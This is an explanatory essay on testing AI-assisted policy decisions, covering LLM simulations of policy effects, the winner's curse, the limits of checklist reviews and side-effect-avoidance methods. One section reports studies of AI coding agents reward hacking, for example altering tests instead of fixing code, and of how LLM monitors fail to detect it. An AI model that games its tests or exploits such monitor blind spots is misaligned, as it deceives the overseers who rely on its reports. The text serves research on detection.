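Governments often need a package of measures. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) searched for packages that would reduce harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against manipulation, which can be combined into more than 2 billion (2³¹) packages.

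The researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It starts with about 200 random packages, scores them, and combines parts of the better ones into new packages, with occasional random changes. It repeats this until it stops finding improvements. The score is

αM − βC + γD.

M is the simulated reduction in harm. A language model rewrites three short stories about the harm, set about five years in the future, as if the package were in force. A model then rates how severe and widespread the harm is in each version. C is the cost, which the researchers, whose backgrounds include law, policy and journalism, estimated themselves. D measures how far members of the public agreed with the measures and thought them a priority. Policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ.

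| Weights | Average number of measures | Fall in severity (on a scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and public preference equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Half for harm, a quarter each for the others | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

Ten extra measures reduced severity by only about half a point. When the search ignored cost, 67 per cent of runs chose at least one measure that the experts considered legally or technically unworkable, such as making it illegal to use AI to misrepresent facts. The simulated score could not reflect this problem because it measured only the harm that the package was supposed to reduce.

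Barnett and colleagues stress that their method measures perceived harm. The model's severity ratings agreed fairly well with people's (a correlation of 0.79), but people can also be wrong about whether a measure in a story would work. In an earlier study, *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) asked 234 people to rate such stories about the European Union's transparency rule for AI. The raters expected the rule to help with harms to labour and well-being but to do little for social cohesion or security.

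### Forecasts of real policy changes

Many simulations are never tested against real outcomes. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review by Larooij and Törnberg, who found that in 15 of 35 studies using language-model agents, the only check was whether the results looked plausible.

*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of how well people and language models predict the effects of policy changes on Weibo, a Chinese social network where users can attach corrections to misleading posts. The test covered five changes from 2023 to 2025, including one that paid people for corrections. Four language models and twelve people who knew the system received the text of each change and up to 90 days of earlier data. They predicted whether each of four measures of activity would rise, fall or stay about the same, both in the first two weeks and in days 29 to 90, for a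 total of 40 questions.

| Forecaster | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.7 |
| Twelve people, on average | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 39.2 |

The right answer was "rise" for 16 of the 40 questions, so always answering "rise" would have scored 40 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher, but the questions concern only five policy changes. After Weibo began to pay people, for example, six of the eight answers were "rise". A forecaster who knew only the most common answer for each policy change would have got 28 questions right, or 70 per cent.

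Fan and colleagues determined the right answers by comparing observed activity with a statistical projection from earlier data, so something other than the policy may have caused some of the changes. They also used the models to help set up an agent-based simulation of daily activity. Its correlation with observed activity ranged from −0.10 to 0.16, depending on the model and the measure. Weibo could perhaps use the forecasts to decide whether it would need more reviewers, but not to schedule their shifts.

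### Forecasts of experiments

Randomised trials provide better evidence of cause and effect because they assign treatment at random. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked language models to forecast study results from the studies' plans. Nearly all the studies were randomised, and their results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average result of the other papers. If the standard deviation of hospital waits were four weeks, an error of 0.053 would be about a day and a half.

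The models also gave a range meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, it did so 75 to 83 per cent of the time. Errors were larger where the range was wider, so officials could treat a wide range as a reason to run a real trial. However, these studies had detailed plans, and the models had to forecast only outcomes that could be specified from those plans.

Other researchers have a model simulate the participants instead of asking it for the result directly. In *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, GPT-4 simulated the answers of representative samples of Americans for 70 American survey experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and real effects in an earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The correlation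 would be perfect even if every predicted effect were twice the real one, so a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes are accurate. Hut and Masoero (2026) compared simulations with 67 past marketing experiments in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* and found that the simulations systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

A language model can simulate people's answers realistically and still misestimate a policy's effects. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated 59,508 people from a 62-country experiment on climate messages. Three small, older language models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as simple regressions, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about twice as large. Choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers made the effect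 estimates worse in eight of nine cases.

One reason may be that simulated people act on their beliefs too consistently. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. A simulated family doctor who approves of the hospital's criteria might likewise follow them more closely than a real one would.

An average can also hide large failures. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) used ten personas to simulate movement in the United Arab Emirates under Covid restrictions. Unlike the researchers behind the lockdown simulation described earlier, they compared their results with observed behaviour. The simulation's average error was 20.7 per cent lower than a statistical model's, but this gain depended on workplaces. The simulation did worse in three of the six categories, and its average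 error across the five categories other than workplaces was about 18 per cent higher than the statistical model's. The test covered only ten dates.

Even an inaccurate simulation can be useful if people who know the setting firsthand see it. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a study in which a simulation's mistakes prompted emergency planners to share practical knowledge. Similarly, a hospital clerk might notice that simulated doctors don't refer patients the way real doctors do.

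### Using one simulator to find and approve a policy

Every simulator makes errors, and a search for the highest score favours policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose staff generate 500 draft policies, none of which would change the number of emergency visits, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 visits a week. On average, the best-scoring draft will appear to prevent about 15 visits a week. If staff run the same simulator again to approve that draft, they will get the same false result.

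Choosing the policy that performs best in a simulator tends to select one whose performance the simulator overestimates. This is called the winner's curse. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that it occurs even if the simulator's errors average out to zero across all policies.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, created artificial data about refugees in which no way of assigning people to cities could improve on random assignment. They then applied a published method that uses a predictive model both to choose the assignments and to evaluate them. The method estimated employment gains of about 60 per cent, all of them false. Earlier studies of refugee placement had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent. After Bastani and colleagues raised the problem, one of the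 teams behind those studies produced estimates that avoid it and still found gains.

Studies commonly evaluate a decision with the same type of model that was used to find it. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that estimated the benefit of an optimised decision. In 53 of them, the evaluation used the same type of model as the search, and in 35 it used the very same model. Barnett's estimates of harm reduction and the LLM Economist's 93 per cent gain both have this weakness. In the LLM Economist, the planner searched for a tax using the same kind of simulated workers that produced the 93 per cent figure.

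### Testing with a second simulator

If a second simulator's errors are unrelated to the first's, the best of the 500 drafts will show no benefit on average in the second simulator. But Bastani and colleagues proved with a simple example that two simulators can share an error.

In a hospital version of their example, t is the share of treatment places that staff book in advance. The benefit rises steadily from 0 to 100 as t goes from 0 to 0.9. It then falls to 0 at t = 1, because no places remain for urgent patients. An analyst with unlimited, accurate data on every value of t fits a straight line through zero. The best-fitting line has a slope of

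100 × (1 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 95.

The line is highest at t = 1, where it predicts a benefit of 95 but the true benefit is 0. A second analyst who fits a line to new data will get the same answer. If the true benefit peaked at t = 0.99, the line would be much more accurate on average, but the plan it recommends would still have no benefit.

A second simulator is most useful if it has a different structure and different data. Barnett and colleagues compared their rating model with two Claude models. The Claude models gave lower ratings, but the reductions in harm did not differ significantly. This makes it less likely that one model's quirks explain the results, although all the models were rating stories. Staff also have to keep the second simulator out of the search for a policy, because if they revise a draft every time it fails, they may end up with one that exploits the errors of both simulators.

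### Varying the assumptions

Modellers can also rerun a simulation with different assumptions to see which ones change the decision. At the hospital, each extra percentage point of weekly risk among refused patients adds about 10 emergency visits a week after a year. If the managers would accept no more than 5 extra visits, the plan fails once that risk exceeds about 1.5 per cent. They can then look for evidence on that risk before spending time on the other assumptions. Varying the assumptions does not help with anything the simulation omits.

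### Running a small real trial

Data from an old randomised trial can sometimes be used to test a new policy without a simulator. Suppose a trial sent refugees to one of two cities at random, and a new policy recommends a city for each refugee. About half will have gone to the recommended city by chance, and their results show how well the policy would have worked. Bastani and colleagues recommend this approach, provided the data weren't used to design the policy. With ten cities, only about a tenth of the refugees would have gone to the recommended one, so the estimate would be much less certain.

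If no such data exist, the hospital can run its own trial. Suppose 100 family practices each refer one patient a week. The hospital applies the stricter criteria to 50 randomly chosen practices and reserves 40 of its 80 weekly places for each group. Each group starts with 720 people waiting. The hospital counts emergency visits by everyone still untreated, including the people it refuses. The table shows the expected totals if the weekly risk is 2 per cent for refused patients and 1 per cent for people on the list. The last column gives the standard deviation of the difference due to chance.

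| Length of trial | Visits, old criteria | Visits, stricter criteria | Difference | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 103 | 112 | 9 | 15 |
| 26 weeks | 222 | 257 | 35 | 22 |
| 52 weeks | 512 | 650 | 138 | 34 |

The trial proposed in the hospital's file would last three months. By then the difference would be smaller than the chance variation, so the managers could easily conclude that the plan was safe. After a year, the difference would be about four times the chance variation.

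The managers should write a stopping rule before the trial begins, while they have no results to defend. They might check at 26 weeks and stop if the difference is more than twice the variation expected by chance. In this example, that rule would end the trial only about a third of the time. A lower threshold or weekly checks would protect patients sooner but would also stop more harmless plans by mistake.

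Some effects appear only when a policy applies to everyone. During the trial, patients the hospital refused could register with a practice still using the old criteria and get a referral there. Once the hospital applied the stricter criteria to all 100 practices, that option would disappear, and the harm could be greater than in the trial.

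## Why checking for known failure modes leaves gaps

Auditors, red teams and AI critics often work from a list of known failure modes, compiled from failures that have happened and failures people can imagine. Reviewers with a good list will find most of the harms on it. They may find a much smaller share of other harms, and tests with planted flaws rarely measure that share. If an organisation then adopts the highest-scoring plan that passes review, it favours plans with unlisted harms that raise the score.

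### Recall on listed and unlisted harms

Suppose a government office receives 1,000 recommendations. Eighty would cause a harm on its list of known harms, 20 would cause a harm that is not on the list, and 900 are harmless. The office's screen catches 95 per cent of the listed harms and, because reviewers happen to notice them, 5 per cent of the unlisted ones.

| Type of harm | Recommendations | Caught | Missed |
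|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Unlisted | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 23 |

The screen catches 77 per cent of all harms. Unlisted harms made up 20 per cent of the total before the screen, but they make up 83 per cent (19 of 23) of those it misses.

The screen is still well worth having. If it raises no false alarms, 923 recommendations pass, and the share that would do harm falls from 10 to 2.5 per cent. But improving the same checks can't achieve much more, because even perfect recall on listed harms would catch only four more harmful recommendations. Raising recall on unlisted harms from 5 to 25 per cent would catch the same number.

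In general, overall recall is

cL + (1 − c)U,

where c is the share of harmful recommendations whose harm is on the list, L is recall for those, and U is recall for the others. A test with planted flaws from the list measures only L. If 200 recommendations had unlisted harms instead of 20, the test would still show 95 per cent, but overall recall would be 31 per cent (86 of 280).

### How much real lists cover

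Few organisations know the value of c for their policies, but some hospitals have compared a list of possible failures with later incidents. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, made this comparison in a German radiotherapy department, where experts had listed 23 ways the standard treatment could go wrong. Staff submitted 304 reports over 15 months. Of the 133 relevant to the list, 91 (68 per cent) matched a listed failure.

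The researchers identified 16 new failure modes from the other 42 reports. In one, a clerk mistypes the details of a patient who has already had radiotherapy, fails to find the existing record and creates a second one. The department rates each failure by how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect it is. The ratings of the new failures did not differ significantly from those of the original 23, so the failures the experts had missed were not just trivial ones. If c were 68 per cent for the government office, its overall recall would be 67 per cent instead of 77.

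Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, found a similar gap at a British cancer centre. A team of seven had listed 36 failure modes for lung radiotherapy, but 13 of 38 reported incidents (34 per cent) were not among them. Nine of the 13 were delays or problems with appointments. Only one, a technical fault, was unpredictable, according to the manufacturer. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* describes hospital teams that listed what could go wrong with two antibiotics and left out missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often. Some of the omissions were therefore ordinary problems that somebody could have listed.

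Radiotherapy staff repeat the same process every day, so a list of known failures for a new policy will probably cover a smaller share of what goes wrong. The figures also include only incidents that people noticed and reported. In the German department, the reporting screen had a button for each listed failure, which may have made those failures easier to report.

### Choosing the highest score after screening

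Of the 923 recommendations that pass the office's screen, 19 have an unlisted harm. If the office picked one at random, it would have about a 2 per cent chance of getting one of these. Suppose it instead picks the one with the highest score on its stated goal. The next table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that recommendations with an unlisted harm score higher on average by the amount in the first column. It also assumes that the four recommendations whose listed harms the screen missed score like the harmless ones.

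| Average gain in score from an unlisted harm (standard deviations) | Chance that the top scorer has an unlisted harm (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 85 |

The screen works equally well in all three rows, but the rows differ in whether the harm improves the score. At the hospital it does, because refusing patients keeps the waiting list short. The theorem about incomplete goals gives a reason to expect such harms. Selecting for a high score does not make a harm more likely if the harm has no effect on the score, and makes it less likely if the harm lowers the score.

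*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) simulated the same process with an automatic safety check. About 39 per cent of the candidates were safe and passed, 1 per cent were unsafe and passed, and the check correctly rejected the rest. With a single candidate, 2.3 per cent of the accepted choices were unsafe. When the system picked the top scorer from 8,192 candidates, that share rose to 99.96 per cent, and the average true value of the choice fell from about 0.79 to 0.20.

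The effect depended on the researchers' design, in which unsafe candidates received extreme overestimates more often than safe ones. Choosing at random among the candidates that passed did not increase the share of unsafe choices, and capping very high scores limited the increase. An office could do something similar by deciding in advance what score is good enough, then using other criteria, such as how easy a plan is to reverse, to choose among the plans that reach it.

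Passing a noisy test also makes a bad plan look better than it is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works through a case equivalent to a change that makes things worse by 1 point, measured with an error whose standard deviation is 1. If an organisation accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, it will accept it about 16 per cent of the time. When it does, the change will appear to improve things by about 0.5 points on average, which overstates its value by about 1.5. The rule rejects most such changes, but a good score is weak evidence that an accepted change is harmless.

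### Looking for unusual behaviour

Reviewers may notice that a plan behaves differently from one they trust even when they cannot name a harm. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 on control policies from their traffic and lockdown simulations. They gave each detector a trusted policy, which people had found acceptable but not ideal. The detector measured how differently another policy would act in the same situations and used that difference to classify it as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies and excluded ambiguous ones, leaving 74 across five tasks.

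The table shows each detector's AUROC, which is the probability that it would rate a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The detectors differed in how they calculated the distance between two policies (Jensen–Shannon or Hellinger) and in whether they used the average or the range of that distance over time.

| Task and flaw in the goal | Average, Jensen–Shannon (%) | Average, Hellinger (%) | Range, Hellinger (%) |
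|---|---|---|---|
| Merging cars, wrong weights | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merging cars, only part of the road counted | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merging cars, speed instead of commute time | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Lockdown, political harm omitted | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. The range detector did best on lockdowns and worst where the goal counted only part of the road. Nobody facing a new problem would know in advance which detector to trust. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so the scores are rough. More fundamentally, a much better plan also differs from the trusted one. At the hospital, evening clinics would look more unusual than a slightly stricter version of the existing criteria.

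Later researchers had language models read records of an AI agent's work and decide whether it had cheated, for example by altering a test instead of fixing the program. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) built on Pan's approach, using 517 records of programming work, about half of which contained at least one of 54 kinds of cheating. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45 per cent when it read records one at a time and 63 per cent when it could compare several. The models were fairly good at identifying mechanical tricks with tests, but much worse at identifying cheating that depended on context, such as misusing a tool.

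The models also tended to call a record harmless if the user in it had accepted the result. An AI critic might make the same mistake with a policy file that shows earlier approvals, so leaving the approvals out is safer.

Training a detector on known cases can make it worse at others. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to recognise cheating in free-text answers. On new examples from the same sources, its AUROC rose from 78 to nearly 100 per cent. On multiple-choice examples, it fell from 59 to 45 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The two sets differed in both format and the kinds of behaviour they covered, so format may explain part of the drop.

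In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on five of six sources of free-text examples and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each source in turn. Performance improved on five of the sources but fell from 87 to 73 per cent on the other. An organisation that tests a detector only on examples like those it was trained on would miss such a failure.

### Merton's causes of unanticipated consequences

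Reviewers can prepare for some kinds of surprise better than others. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton described five reasons why people fail to foresee the effects of their actions: ignorance, error, immediate interest, basic values and self-defeating predictions.

A common error is to assume that what worked before will work again. A list can address this by including questions about where the evidence for a plan came from and how conditions there differed. For example, stricter referral criteria that worked in a city with plenty of clinics may fail in a town with none.

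Immediate interest means wanting the intended result so much that one ignores other effects. The hospital's managers may do this if the government publishes only waiting times. People can also act on basic values without considering the consequences, because they believe the action itself is right. A list can require reviewers to consider who loses from a plan, but someone who wants the plan badly enough may answer "nobody" and move on, so an independent reviewer helps more here than a longer list.

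A self-defeating prediction makes itself false by changing people's behaviour. If the hospital announced that evening clinics would shorten the wait, more patients might ask for a referral and the wait might not fall. Reviewers can routinely ask how people will react to a prediction, but they will still need a simulation, a trial or a good guess to answer.

Sometimes people could find the information but lack the time or money. The managers, for example, could phone 50 refused patients and ask what they did next. In other cases, the knowledge does not exist yet. Manufacturers started using CFCs in refrigerators around 1930, partly because the chemicals were not flammable or very toxic. Scientists first warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer in 1974. A reviewer in 1930 could have included "harm to the environment" on a checklist and honestly reported that there was none.

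### A government list of hidden risks

*The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) shows how a careful team uses a list. Government Communications, the UK government's communications service, wrote it after introducing Assist, an AI tool for its staff. The toolkit covers the effects of giving people AI tools, not the effects of AI-generated policies, but its procedure could suit either.

The toolkit has six categories:

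- poor or inaccurate output that people use in their work
- use of a tool for tasks it does badly
- people's feelings about AI, and what its introduction signals to them
- changes to work and organisation
- ethics
- loss of human contact and too much reliance on technology

Each category comes with questions, such as whether a tool could take over the easy tasks and leave staff with too much demanding work. In the toolkit's example, an imaginary employee, Marco, becomes tired and less productive after a tool takes over the routine emails that used to give him a rest. A manager who expected only to save time might easily miss that.

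The Assist team interviewed users, read a sample of their early prompts and held workshops. It identified more than 100 possible risks and chose 33 to monitor. According to the toolkit, any intervention also contains "unknown unknowns". The team reviews the risks on its list every fortnight, and over time it has dropped some and added others. This is sensible, but the additions came after staff had begun using Assist. Officials deciding whether to adopt a policy have only the first version of such a list.

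Lists like this take little effort to use, preserve what earlier teams learned, and ensure that all reviewers ask the same questions of every plan. Government Communications argues that without such a structure, office politics, media attention or personal preference can determine which risks people consider. In the example of the 1,000 recommendations, the list stops 76 harmful ones, and an office that replaced it with a search for unexpected harms would let most of those 76 through.

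Combining several lists increases coverage. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of existing lists of AI risks, sorted the risks into 24 groups and found that the average list covered eight of them, with a range from one to 20. A later version draws on 74 lists. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), the repository has become so comprehensive that it is hard to use in practice. Going through hundreds of risks for every recommendation takes time, and tired reviewers may start marking risks as checked without considering them.

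### Can broad categories cover new cases?

Supporters of lists can reply that an entry doesn't have to describe a specific harm. "Gaming" covers every way of exploiting a rule, including ways nobody has tried, and "burden shifting" covers any cost that a plan moves onto someone else. A reviewer who asked where the hospital's plan shifts a burden would soon think of the refused patients, even if no earlier plan had refused anyone. In the formula above, broad categories raise c.

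The reply is largely right when the mechanism is familiar and only the setting is new. Government Communications' *IN CASE*, a set of questions for checking policy and communication ideas, has a category for signalling, the unspoken messages a measure sends. Applying this category to the hospital suggests an effect not yet discussed. Family doctors might conclude from the stricter criteria that the hospital wants fewer patients, and stop referring some who qualify. Even the hospital's count of refusals would not include those patients.

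Quan and colleagues also provide some support. They asked six ordinary language models whether an AI system had cheated, without naming the category of cheating or giving them any special training. The best model had an AUROC of 96 per cent and the weakest 82 per cent. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long records of agents using tools than on other material. (A policy file is also long, though it is a different kind of document.)

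The main drawback is false alarms. In the same test, the models wrongly flagged between 2.2 and 35.3 per cent of the honest examples. Suppose the office asks a broad question about each of the 923 recommendations that passed its first screen, and this catches 10 of the 19 unlisted harms. At the lower rate, it would also flag about 20 of the 900 harmless recommendations, so one flag in three would be right. At the higher rate, it would flag about 318 of them, and staff would have to investigate about 328 recommendations to find the 10 harmful ones, so only 3 per cent of the flags would be right.

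Shu (2026), in *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions*, tested broad categories on public policy itself. The test has 96 real policy cases from eight areas, including housing, health and finance. For each case, it identifies which of seven types of risk matter most:

- capture by organised interests
- gaming
- burden shifting
- instability
- uncertainty
- irreversibility
- unequal effects on different groups

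Shu's simulator had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.42. Its recall was perfect because it flagged all seven risks in every case, which a reviewer could do without reading the policy. The precision implies that about three of the seven risks (0.42 × 7) mattered in a typical case. Shu acknowledges this and adds a harder test, in which the simulator may name only the most important risks.

| Risks named per case | Recall | Precision |
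|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Top three | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Top two | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The results in the last two rows are more informative, but they depend heavily on Shu's judgement. Shu designed the test, built the simulator and is the paper's only author. The simulator works from scores for each case, such as how vulnerable the policy is to gaming, rather than from a policy document, and those scores are part of the test itself. No outside experts coded the 32 cases in a second, internal check. Shu acknowledges these limits and notes that nobody has compared the predictions with what happened after adoption.

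Even with independent coding, the test could not measure how much the seven categories leave out. The answer key excludes effects that fit none of them, so no method loses marks for missing those effects. To measure this, researchers would have to collect the actual effects of policies without the categories in mind, then count how many fit, much as the radiotherapy departments did with their incident reports.

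The usefulness of a broad category also depends on what the reviewer knows. "Changes to work and organisation" leads to Marco's problem only if someone realises that dull tasks can be restful. "Burden shifting" fits almost every policy, so a reviewer can tick it without having learned anything. Requiring reviewers to name who bears the burden, how it reaches them and roughly how large it is would remove many empty warnings. The hospital's managers can do little with a warning that their plan "may shift burdens", but if they are told that family doctors will have to look after 20 more untreated patients every week, they can phone a few practices and ask whether they could cope. The requirement would also remove some correct warnings from people who sense a problem but cannot yet explain it. The office could keep these unexplained warnings in a separate file and give someone a few days to follow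 them up.

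## Searching for changes that nobody listed

A reviewer can also start with changes instead of harms. The reviewer predicts, usually by simulation, what the world would look like with and without the recommendation, and reports every difference that was not part of the goal. People then decide which differences matter. This avoids one limit of lists, because a harm can appear in the report without anyone having thought of it first.

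For the hospital, the comparison after one year would look like this:

| Fact | Without the plan | With the stricter criteria | Did the goal ask for the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the last person on the list | 31 weeks | 18 weeks | Yes |
| People on the list | 2,480 | 1,440 | No |
| Referrals refused each week | 0 | 20 | No |
| People refused so far | 0 | 1,040 | No |
| Patients treated each week | 80 | 80 | No change |

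The list is 1,040 people shorter and the hospital has refused 1,040 people, so a manager can see where the patients went. The comparison needs a world model that counts refusals, but it doesn't need a rule that refusals are bad. If the model tracked only the total number of untreated people, on the list or off it, both columns would show 2,480 and the report would be empty.

### Changing as few facts as possible

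*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) builds this comparison into the software that writes the plan. It describes the world as a set of true-or-false facts, and each action as switching some of them. The software adds 1 to a plan's score for each fact the plan changes that the goal did not mention, and looks for the plan with the lowest score.

In the main example, a robot truck has to cross a grid to reach a factory. It leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares on the way, but its only goal is to reach the factory.

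Minimizing the number of changed facts helped very little. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts and cut the animals off from all three goals. The plan with the fewest changes altered 13 and still blocked all three. This method counts every oily square equally, so it does not favor plans in which the truck cleans the squares that the animals need.

Klassen and colleagues therefore also counted what a plan prevents others from doing. They list possible goals for each person, animal or machine that might act afterwards, and give the plan the score

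Σ w × b,

where b is 1 if the plan makes a goal impossible and 0 if it does not. The weight w reflects how likely or how important the goal is. With equal weights, the plan with the lowest score blocked one of the three animal goals instead of all three. Another version counts existing plans that would stop working. This is stricter, because the raccoon might still be able to reach the fountain but have to find a new route.

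The researchers tried 12 problems. In the 11 problems besides the truck problem, protecting goals left every listed goal achievable. In one problem about floor tiles, the plan that changed the fewest facts blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable.

A simple count could cause the same problem at the hospital. The stricter criteria change a referral form and produce some refusal letters. Evening clinics change opening hours, nurses' shifts, the pharmacy's hours and the cleaning schedule, so a planner that minimised the number of changed facts might well choose the stricter criteria. A planner that counted blocked goals would instead count the 20 patients a week who couldn't get treatment under the stricter criteria. Evening clinics would stop none of those patients from getting treatment, but would count as blocking another ward from filling its shifts.

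Someone still has to list whose goals count. Klassen and colleagues warn that a system protecting the listed goals could disrupt the environment even more and block goals that nobody listed. But listing the people around a hospital and what they want is probably easier than listing every way a plan could harm them.

The method also checks only what others can do after the plan has finished, and assumes that nobody else acts in the meantime. But family doctors would react to the hospital's criteria within weeks. Computing time is another limit. Planning for the truck took 0.5 seconds when the software ignored side effects and 38 seconds when it protected goals. When the researchers tripled the number of objects in a storage problem by adding irrelevant ones, the time needed to prepare the problem rose from about 1 second to about 50.

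### Asking which changes people allow

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed that software treat every change as forbidden until a person allows it, instead of minimising changes. Their example is a robot that has to turn off a switch across a building. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot has been told that it may change its own position and the switch, but not whether it may change anything else.

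The software asks only about relevant changes, because the person would soon lose patience with questions about everything. A change is relevant if the best plan would include it under at least some of the person's possible answers. For example, the software does not need to ask about a box that is not on any useful route.

If the robot can ask only once, about a limited number of changes, the software chooses the question with the smallest possible regret. The regret of a question Q is

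the maximum of u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C),

taken over every other question Q′ and every set C of changes that the person might allow. Here u is the value of the best plan available after the answer.

Suppose the hospital's planning software can ask the managers about only one change. Borrowing nurses from another ward would cut the wait by 10 weeks, and paying a private clinic would cut it by 6. The software should ask about the nurses, because that makes the worst case less bad. If the managers refuse but would have allowed the clinic, the hospital misses a 6-week cut. If the software asks about the clinic instead, the managers might refuse when they would have allowed the nurses, and the hospital would miss a 10-week cut.

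Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. A simpler method that built each question one plan at a time did nearly as well when the question covered few carpets, but worse when it covered more. Choosing the question carefully made little difference once it could cover almost every carpet.

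That work assumes the robot already has a safe plan and is looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses the case where the robot has none. The robot tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average.

One of their examples fits the hospital's evening clinics well. Suppose the clinics need permission to open the building in the evening, and either permission to borrow nurses or permission to hire temporary ones. The chance of approval is 50 per cent for the building and 60 per cent for each kind of nurse. It seems natural to start with a request that is likely to succeed, but asking about the nurses first takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the building first takes

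1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.

Half the time, the managers refuse to open the building and the software has nothing more to ask. Otherwise, it asks about one kind of nurse and, if the managers refuse, asks about the other kind.

To choose a question without working through every possible sequence, Zhang and colleagues score how much an answer would help to settle the matter either way. A "yes" helps to remove the obstacles to a plan, and a "no" rules plans out. There are two obstacles here: a closed building, and a refusal of both kinds of nurse. There are also two plans, one for each kind of nurse. Each score is

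(chance of yes × share of obstacles removed or reduced) + (chance of no × share of plans ruled out).

For the building, this is 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. For borrowed nurses, it is 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5, so the building comes first. In tests with up to 14 carpets, this rule and another that takes slightly more computation needed nearly as few questions as the best possible sequence. Finding the best sequence took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets.

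With this method, the software would have to ask whether refusals are allowed to rise from 0 to 20 a week under the original plan. A manager who had never considered the refused patients would then have to consider them. A manager and a family doctor may give different answers. A yes or no may also be too crude. The 2018 paper mentions conditional permission, such as allowing inner doors to stay open as long as the outer doors are closed. The hospital might similarly allow five refusals a week if refused patients have an urgent route back.

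### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

A person may be unavailable, or there may be too many changes to ask about. Software can then subtract a penalty from a plan's score for differences from the baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form:

adjusted score = score on the stated goal − λ × distance from the baseline.

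The weight λ determines how much the distance matters. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the distance by how much an action changes the ability to achieve other goals. They call the method attainable utility preservation (AUP). If Qᵢ is the best result that the system could still achieve on another goal i, the distance is

Σ |Qᵢ(with the action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(doing nothing).

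Suppose two other goals are to treat a newly referred patient and to staff the other wards. If the hospital does nothing, their attainable values are 0.9 and 0.7, which add up to 1.6. Plan A scores 1.0 on the stated goal and lowers the value for the new patient to 0.6. Plan B scores 0.9 and lowers it only to 0.85. Neither affects the wards. The adjusted scores are

A: 1.0 − λ × 0.3 ÷ 1.6 = 1.0 − 0.1875λ

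B: 0.9 − λ × 0.05 ÷ 1.6 = 0.9 − 0.03125λ.

They are equal at λ = 0.1 ÷ 0.15625 = 0.64, and above that weight B is better.

| Weight λ | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

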